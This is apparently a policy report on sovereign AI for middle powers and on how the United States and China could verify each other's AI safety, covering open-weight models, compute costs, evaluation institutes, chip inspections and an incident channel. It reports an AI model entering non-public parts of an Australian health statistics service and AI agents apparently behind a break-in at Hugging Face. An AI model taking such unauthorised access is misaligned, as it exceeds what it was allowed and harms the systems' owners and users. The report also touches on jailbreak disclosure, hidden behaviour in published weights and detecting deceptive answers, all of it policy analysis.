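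Most countries that want a national model adapt an open-weight one. Of the 25 projects that disclose their starting point, 14 used Meta's Llama. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about 40% of model projects now train from scratch, partly because governments fear losing their foreign suppliers. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters (weights), far below the 2.8 trillion in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of the Llama models.

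Control over data means deciding who may train on a country's records and recordings, and where the questions officials type into chatbots go. Control over evaluation means a country having its own testers. A government can use the law to enforce its control over the other layers, because it can bind anyone who sells or uses AI on its territory, wherever the developer trained the model.

Countries without frontier laboratories have regulated general-purpose AI cautiously. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 countries without a frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Most of the binding duties fall on the companies and agencies that use AI rather than on the developers.

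### Training a model and running one

Countries often announce programmes to train models when they mostly need to run them (inference). Training and inference have very different costs. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If that continues, a country that can barely afford a $500 million frontier run today would need about $2.9 billion for one in two years. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which they call the working unit of the frontier in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts.

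Matching an existing model gets cheaper over time. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a training run that costs $100 million now should cost about $12.5 million in two years, even without better chips. A determined country can therefore always build a model that performs as well as an older one.

To run a model, a country needs the weights and enough hardware to hold them. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model alone would take 35 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. At $30,000 each, 64 chips cost about $1.9 million before servers, networking and electricity, and a government serving several ministries would need many such clusters.

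Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for four forms of control that these countries could achieve. The last column of the table adds what each one leaves exposed.

| Form of control | What it provides | Indicative cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Domestic data centres that serve models to government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The supply of new chips and better models |
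| Data and law | Authority over data, and power to audit systems in use | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Access to foreign models |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | The supply of new models to adapt |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent tests, and people who can run and adapt AI | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Access to the models that need testing |

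### Is evaluation the cheapest useful form of sovereignty?

An evaluation institute costs tens of millions of dollars a year, far less than a frontier model, and can examine systems its country could never build. For a government with little money, though, adapting a model to a national language costs less, and a data law probably does too. The cost of evaluation also recurs. At $30 million a year, it comes to $300 million over a decade, as much as a substantial set of data centres for running models.

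The better argument for evaluation is that it makes the rest of the spending more effective. A ministry that plans to use an open-weight model needs to know how easily an attacker can hijack it, and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek showed how much this varies between models. AISI also used its hacking tests to advise British organisations on their own defences, and that advice stays useful whoever supplies their AI.

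Testing can also prepare a country to lose access to foreign models. Suppose an electricity company uses an American model to sort security alerts, and 100 of the alerts in a month come from real attacks. Testers find that the American model misses one of these and an open-weight substitute misses four. The company can then plan which alerts people should check if it has to switch, rather than discovering the difference during an emergency.

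However, an evaluation institute can't restore a service, and it may lose access along with everyone else. Britain, Japan and Canada test models by agreement with the developers, according to Schwab and colleagues. If an export order stops a developer from serving foreigners, a foreign institute has no legal claim to an exception. Its old results would soon be outdated, and it could keep testing only the models whose weights it holds.

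Even when evaluators have full access, a bad result may have no consequences. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries without such powers could share records of serious incidents with that office. This would let them benefit from the EU's market power, but they would have no say in how the EU used it. Countries could also give their own institutes more authority. Without waiting for an international agreement, a health ministry could refuse to buy any model that the national institute hadn't tested.

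### Britain, South Korea, Japan and India

These four countries all pay for AI computing power and have a safety institute, so they are a fair test of whether spending on computing power comes with spending on safety.

Britain, which has the most developed testing, has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Spread over five years, that is £400 million a year, and AISI's budget of roughly $80 million is about 15% of that annual amount. Capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second) within a year of the plan's launch in January 2025, but it is still far below the frontier. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol at the centre of the programme, draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

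When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised the institute's testers priority use of public supercomputers. There is no public sign that companies must submit their models for testing in return for using these machines. An obvious first candidate for such a requirement would be the national open-weight model that a group of British firms is building on Isambard-AI and plans to release in late 2026.

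India's priorities are unusually clear because its cabinet published a budget breakdown when it approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The five-year budget of about 10,372 crore rupees allocated 4,563 crore (about $550 million) to computing power and 20 crore (about $2.5 million) to "safe and trusted AI", less than 0.5% of the computing amount. The budget covers more than testing, and later spending may differ from the plan. Still, the allocation fits Schwab and colleagues' finding that India publishes evaluation methods and leaves others to apply them. India also has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country.

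In 2025, South Korea set aside about 1.46 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) to buy some 13,000 advanced chips. It has had an AI safety institute since November 2024 and a general AI law since January 2026. The law requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce the risks, but the country's own flagship models may fall below that threshold.

One of them is A.X K1, which a group led by SK Telecom developed with government support. CNAS records that it uses 33 billion of its parameters at a time and learned from about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token:

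6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴

That is about a fiftieth of the Korean threshold. Setting the threshold for frontier models is reasonable, but the strictest safety duties then don't cover the models in the public programme. CNAS lists a government agency as the project's benchmark evaluator, so officials already compare these models' capabilities. They could add safety tests to the same exercise at little extra cost.

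Japan has concentrated on economic benefits. Chatham House describes an approach centred on productivity, with Nvidia as a partner. In April 2024 the government offered five companies up to ¥72.5 billion, then about $470 million, towards AI computing facilities, and it later announced a much larger plan for chips and AI. Japan's safety institute can test a developer's models only if the developer agrees. But Japan has the clearest link between public money and evidence of safety. A June 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI specifies the evidence that suppliers should provide. The guideline isn't binding and doesn't cover the computing power that the state subsidises.

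How much Japan and South Korea spend on testing is less clear. Schwab and colleagues recorded which bodies exist and their mandates, but not whether those bodies have the staff or money to fulfill them. None of the four countries appears to make its support for computing power depend on safety testing. Britain and India also spend very different amounts on safety, so buying chips doesn't by itself lead a government to build the capacity to test what runs on them.

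### A permanent periphery?

Anton Leicht, who warned in 2025 against a security takeover of AI, thinks many of these countries have the wrong strategy. As Schwab and colleagues summarise two of his essays, he argues that a country with no frontier developer suffers the disruption from AI but gets few of the gains. He thinks such a country's domestic rules were never likely to constrain American laboratories, and that trying to constrain them is now counterproductive. He also argues that these countries' drive for sovereignty is a misjudged reflex that will leave them on a "permanent periphery", and that they should concentrate on how people use AI.

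The survey by Schwab and colleagues supports part of this. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions it covers requires developers to have their models evaluated. But Schwab and colleagues think governments can still fix much of this at home, for instance by connecting their testers to someone with the power to act. Leicht's advice leaves room for government purchasing rules, since they also govern how people use AI. He objects to those that favour domestic suppliers, because they can lock a country into worse products.

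Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, works out what real independence would cost. He imagines the EU, Canada and Australia founding a joint laboratory, with Britain, Japan and South Korea free to join later. He estimates a total of about $500 billion over four years, with these main items:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep the public and host regions on side | $80 billion |
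| Researchers and other staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says his figures for chips could be well off, and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. The laboratory would also need American chips. He suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington blocks the sale, but calls this threat a highly risky bet.

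His main argument against a smaller, cheaper project is that it is pointless as a response to the danger of being cut off, whether or not the United States restricts its best models. If it does restrict them, a developer a few months behind is no substitute, and will find it harder to copy models it can't see. If it keeps selling them, everyone else would do better to buy them.

This leaves out an interruption that lasts for weeks, as happened in June. A hospital that loses its model for 18 days would be better off with one that is six months behind than with none. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to the essay, guywj praises the essay's honesty about costs but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. Leicht himself doubts that governments will find the money. Tom Reed, who interviewed him, presents the joint laboratory as Leicht's recommendation, but the essay describes it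 as the right plan only if American AI is both indispensable and unreliable. For now, Leicht prefers deals that guarantee access.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht describes a "compute-for-access" deal. A country builds data centres that American developers need to serve their customers, and the developers guarantee it access to frontier models on terms at least as good as those in the American market. Norway or Canada could offer land and electricity. But the June directive bound the developer, so a promise from Anthropic alone would not have protected access. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to give the assurances, with published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and some form of remedy. Leicht also says that no economic incentive really binds the American executive branch, which is a reason to doubt that even government assurances would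 hold in a crisis.

Countries can take a middle course by pooling resources. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists sharing sovereignty as one of four strategies, alongside specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, and hedging between suppliers. Brookings recommends binding agreements under which middle powers buy AI from one another, which would give their companies a larger market. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. These would be much smaller than Colossus 2, a single American site with roughly 550,000 chips, but ample for running models. Small countries could also pool evaluation. Schwab and colleagues caution that the better-funded partner tends to choose the methods and the agenda, so a country with unusual needs, such as a language that few others test, would still want some testers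 of its own.

### Open weights as a hedge

A copy of an open-weight model on a government's own computers keeps working whatever the US or Chinese government decides. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight fallback. These organisations should store the weights themselves, because a fallback on someone else's cloud can disappear as quickly as the service it is meant to replace. They should also keep enough hardware to run the model and practise switching to it.

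The hedge gets weaker as the stored model ages. China could stop its companies from publishing future models, and a country that had relied on them would be left with the last one it downloaded. The United States could also restrict access to Chinese models. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, 179 start-up founders and companies urged it to keep them available. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open-weight models more broadly, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can't inspect closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington that week.

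The start-ups' letter usefully distinguishes a service run by a company in a hostile state from published weights that someone runs in their own country. The service can send data abroad, and it can be switched off. Published weights can't be switched off remotely, but they may still contain flaws or hidden behaviour from training, which running the model domestically doesn't remove. A government needs evaluators to look for these before it relies on the model.

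Criminals can also get Kimi K3's weights and train the safeguards out. A country can't prevent this by declining to use the model itself. A government that publishes its own model adds to the risk, though the small national models in the CNAS index probably add little. The danger will grow if sovereignty programmes produce more capable models and release them without testing.

### What Galileo suggests

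Allies have duplicated an American technology before. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal from its GPS navigation satellites less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe responded by building Galileo, China developed BeiDou, and Russia restored its neglected GLONASS network, together spending tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that when the whole world depends on something that one state controls, even its friends will build their own, because they never fully believe its assurances. They think the problem is worse with AI, because the private companies that provide it also have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

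Galileo's history also shows how long a country may have to wait for its own system. Europeans went on using GPS until Galileo began its first services in December 2016. The United States and the EU had agreed in 2004 to make the two systems compatible, and most new phones now use both. Europe had more bargaining power because it was visibly building an alternative. Access deals and domestic capacity may therefore support each other, which makes Leicht's choice between them less stark.

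The comparison with Galileo is least helpful on cost. A navigation system that can locate a car to within a few metres will still be good enough in ten years, so Europe could catch up by building one. A frontier model is out of date within months, and its successor costs more. A closer equivalent to Galileo would be a shared network of data centres and testers that keeps a tested open-weight model ready to run. Several middle powers could fund that together for less than 1% of the cost of Leicht's laboratory.

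## Can rival states check each other's AI safety?

Allies can pool their testers because they broadly trust each other. The United States and China would have to check each other without that trust. Their checks would have to reveal enough to show that each country is keeping its promise, without exposing secrets the other could steal or targets it could attack.

### Why arms control is rare

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to arm less, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this explanation is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove it is complying can let inspectors in. But inspectors also see other things, so someone who visits a military base to look for banned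 missiles learns how to attack the base.

A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it (the transparency requirement). Monitoring must also not give the side doing it such an advantage that it would rather attack or arm itself than keep the deal (the security requirement).

Coe and Vaynman write the transparency requirement as an inequality. Leaving out the discount they apply to later payoffs, a state has no reason to cheat secretly if:

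(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

- λ is the chance that a secret project succeeds before the next check.
- τ is the chance that monitoring catches a project that hasn't yet succeeded.
- S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, which the cheat loses once exposed.
- G is what the cheat gains if the project succeeds.
- k is the cost of the project.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, which a state suffers if its project is caught or if it succeeds and so reveals itself, and the right side is the expected gain. Suppose G is 50, S is 8, k is 1 and a secret project has a 10% chance of succeeding. Monitoring then has to catch at least 44% of attempts. If only the chance of success changes, rising to 15%, monitoring has to catch 78%. If the most intrusive inspections the state can safely allow would catch 60%, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second.

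Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how badly checks on a rival state can go. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. They reached no such deal on armies and air forces, where verification would have needed inspections.

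The conflicts that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, although the trade-off may not have caused all of it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* instead emphasizes that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. This fits AI at present, since President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But a leader who can't check on a rival also has less reason to want a deal, so better verification could make governments more willing to negotiate.

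### A limit on training runs

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, a run of that size would occupy 100,000 chips for about 290 days.

Satellites could find a 100,000-chip site from its buildings and power supply, but they couldn't show whether the chips were training one huge model or serving millions of customers. A cheating state might also split the training run across ten sites of 10,000 chips, if its engineers could make training work over the distance between them. Each site would draw perhaps 13 to 18 megawatts and look like an ordinary commercial data centre. Satellites and spies alone would therefore probably not provide the required transparency.

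A limit on the size of data centres would be much easier to check from space, just as limits on warships were easy for spies to check. But it would also restrict the hospitals and companies that rent computing power in those centres. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma for states, which want to curb a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones.

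Inspectors would have to enter the data centers to check the training itself. They would count the chips, compare the total with a register and sample records of what the chips had computed. They would also see the layout of the power and cooling systems, which would be useful to a saboteur. That is a serious problem if the two countries are also deterring each other with threats of sabotage. The training code contains algorithms that a rival would like to copy. In China, a count of the chips would help American officials estimate how many were smuggled and how many Huawei can make.

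Inspections carry different risks for the United States and China. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be safer for a state with a free press and civilian-owned sites, because outsiders already know a lot about it and the sites hold fewer military secrets. That description fits the United States better than China. But American developers are ahead, so they probably have more algorithms worth stealing.

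Engineers can ease the trade-off by designing checks that reveal less. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This protects secrets well, but a busy chip may only be serving customers. The operator would then have to explain what the chip was doing, which could reveal the secrets.

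The limit would also have to fall over time. At the current rate of algorithmic improvement, a training run of about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations could achieve in two years what a run of 10²⁷ achieves today. It would need an eighth of the chips and be easier to hide, so inspections would have to become more intrusive. Belfield says regulators instead intend their thresholds to rise, so that they cover only a few leading systems. That makes sense for supervising the frontier, but keeping a particular level of capability out of reach would require a falling threshold.

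Even a perfectly enforced limit wouldn't show that the smaller models are safe. Checking how a rival's model behaves is easier when its developer publishes the weights. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without sending anyone to China. Chinese testers can't do the same with the leading American models because the weights are private.

### Which safety work can rivals share?

A state can make its rival's AI safer without inspections by publishing its own safety research. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the United States discovered a better way to detect deceptive answers and kept it secret, other countries would carry on with less safe methods, and the risk that one of them loses control of its AI wouldn't change. If the United States published the method, everyone could become safer. It would also keep its lead, because the method wouldn't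 help anyone train a bigger model.

The post acknowledges that some alignment methods also improve capability. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can make the model better behaved and more useful. The post argues that other methods, such as monitoring systems and tools for seeing inside a model, add little capability. For mixed methods, it suggests removing the details that help capability and accepting a small disadvantage where this is impossible.

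That approach is sensible, but it contradicts the post's claim that publishing has no strategic disadvantage. The claim is particularly weak for armed forces. A commander won't rely on an agent that ignores orders, so a method that makes the agent obey also makes it a better weapon. Rosenblatt and Berg argued that the country that solves alignment will win the race. If they are right, governments have a strong reason to keep their best methods secret. Publishing a method also doesn't show that the rival has adopted it.

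The table below runs from the work that is easiest to share to the work that is riskiest.

| Safety work | What a rival could misuse | A safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Questions about weapons; developers could also train models to pass | Publish the procedure and keep the dangerous questions secret |
| Incident reports | Unfixed software flaws, and details of how a developer runs its models | Send a warning at once and the technical details after the repair |
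| Alignment methods | Techniques that also make models more capable | Publish monitoring tools; review mixed methods case by case |
| Dangerous-capability results | Working attacks or recipes, and a guide to which models are worth stealing | Share summary scores in confidence and withhold the rest |

The post counts the results of attempts to break a model's safeguards as safe to publish, which is true of failure rates but not of jailbreaks that still work, because attackers could use them. Governments should treat a working jailbreak like a software flaw and give the developer time to fix it before publishing it.

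### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept these inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield proposes AI equivalents of both. An International AI Agency would share the benefits of AI and check that its members regulate frontier developers properly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system of regulation couldn't import the most advanced chips.

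The inspectors would mainly count chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a register, and officials would track it from owner to owner and audit random samples. At large data centres, they could compare their findings with the operator's reports on how it used the chips.

Belfield's best argument for comparing AI to nuclear technology is that even fewer companies make the key goods for AI. Each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. In 2024 he also estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which would be very hard to hide.

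Nuclear inspectors can use the amount of missing material to estimate how many bombs a state could build, because each bomb needs its own supply. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one. Counting chips does not allow a similar estimate for AI, because the same chips can train one model after another, and anyone who holds a finished model's weights can copy them. Inspectors could account for every chip in a country without knowing how many copies of a dangerous model existed or who had them.

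The NPT also allows five countries, including the United States and China, to keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA doesn't inspect their arsenals. Washington and Moscow limited theirs through separate treaties. An AI agency built on the same bargain would mostly inspect countries that have no frontier developers. It could help the main rivals check each other only if they accepted the inspections that the nuclear powers refused.

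Access to chips may not be enough to persuade China. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tried to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also thought China was probably many years behind, so offering better chips could still have some value. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites.

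The inspectors who enforce the ban on chemical weapons may be a better model than the IAEA, because they visit ordinary commercial plants. Their treaty allows "managed access", under which a plant can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during certain inspections. These protections are harder to apply in a data centre, where inspectors need to examine the computers themselves.

### What the allied institutes test together

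The closest thing to an international body of testers is a network of government AI institutes that started work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

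In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in method could change the results. The second exercise, in early 2025, tested models in several languages, and a third that summer tested AI agents.

Rival states would need to agree on test procedures, including how many attempts to allow, before they could trust each other's scores. If a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, a tester who tries once will usually see the attack fail, while a tester who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. Without an agreed number of attempts, two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the same model is dangerous.

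Belfield thinks an international agency could grow out of this network. For now, the network has no right to enter a data centre or demand a model, and its members cooperate voluntarily.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began discussing AI in their trade talks in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the first of these discussions. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent said he hoped to reach a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and groups outside any government's control.

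At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American government promised another exchange "by November" and the Chinese government promised one "in November".

A recent case in Australia shows how the channel could be used. In June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records were accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the same thing happened to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might mistake it for an American government attack. A quick warning from Washington could prevent a dangerous response.

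However, a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either side would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The agent's logs would be better evidence than a phone call, but they could also reveal how the model works and what it can do, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies even to a hotline.

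The two governments would also need a way to learn about incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each should first require its leading companies to report serious ones. The governments would then have to agree when to notify each other. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to a website could be enough to require notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

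Even with a clear threshold, a developer can't give a warning until it knows what happened. OpenAI says it took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. EconoTimes reports that, as of 17 November, the governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should follow an alert.

Chinese commentators have asked for more detailed rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that the two sides define what counts as a major risk, set deadlines for reporting and decide what happens if one side fails to report. It also proposes including more countries. Deadlines and penalties would make the channel more reliable, but each side would also need a way to discover incidents the other had hidden.

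Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA notes that this agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

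TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely difficult because a missile launch looks the same from the outside whether an officer or a program chose the target. Proving which one did would mean opening command systems that both armies keep secret. The promise may still influence how each army designs its own systems, but it gives a rival very little assurance.

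Public reports do not establish whether the November exchange took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Abiri, the critic of "Regulation Sacrifice", wrote the Caixin article and wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

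Bessent had already said he expected to exchange good practice in testing models before release. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, but comparing test methods wouldn't need one. American and Chinese testers could run the same published test on the same open-weight model, as the allied institutes did in 2024, and neither government would have to let an inspector into a data centre.
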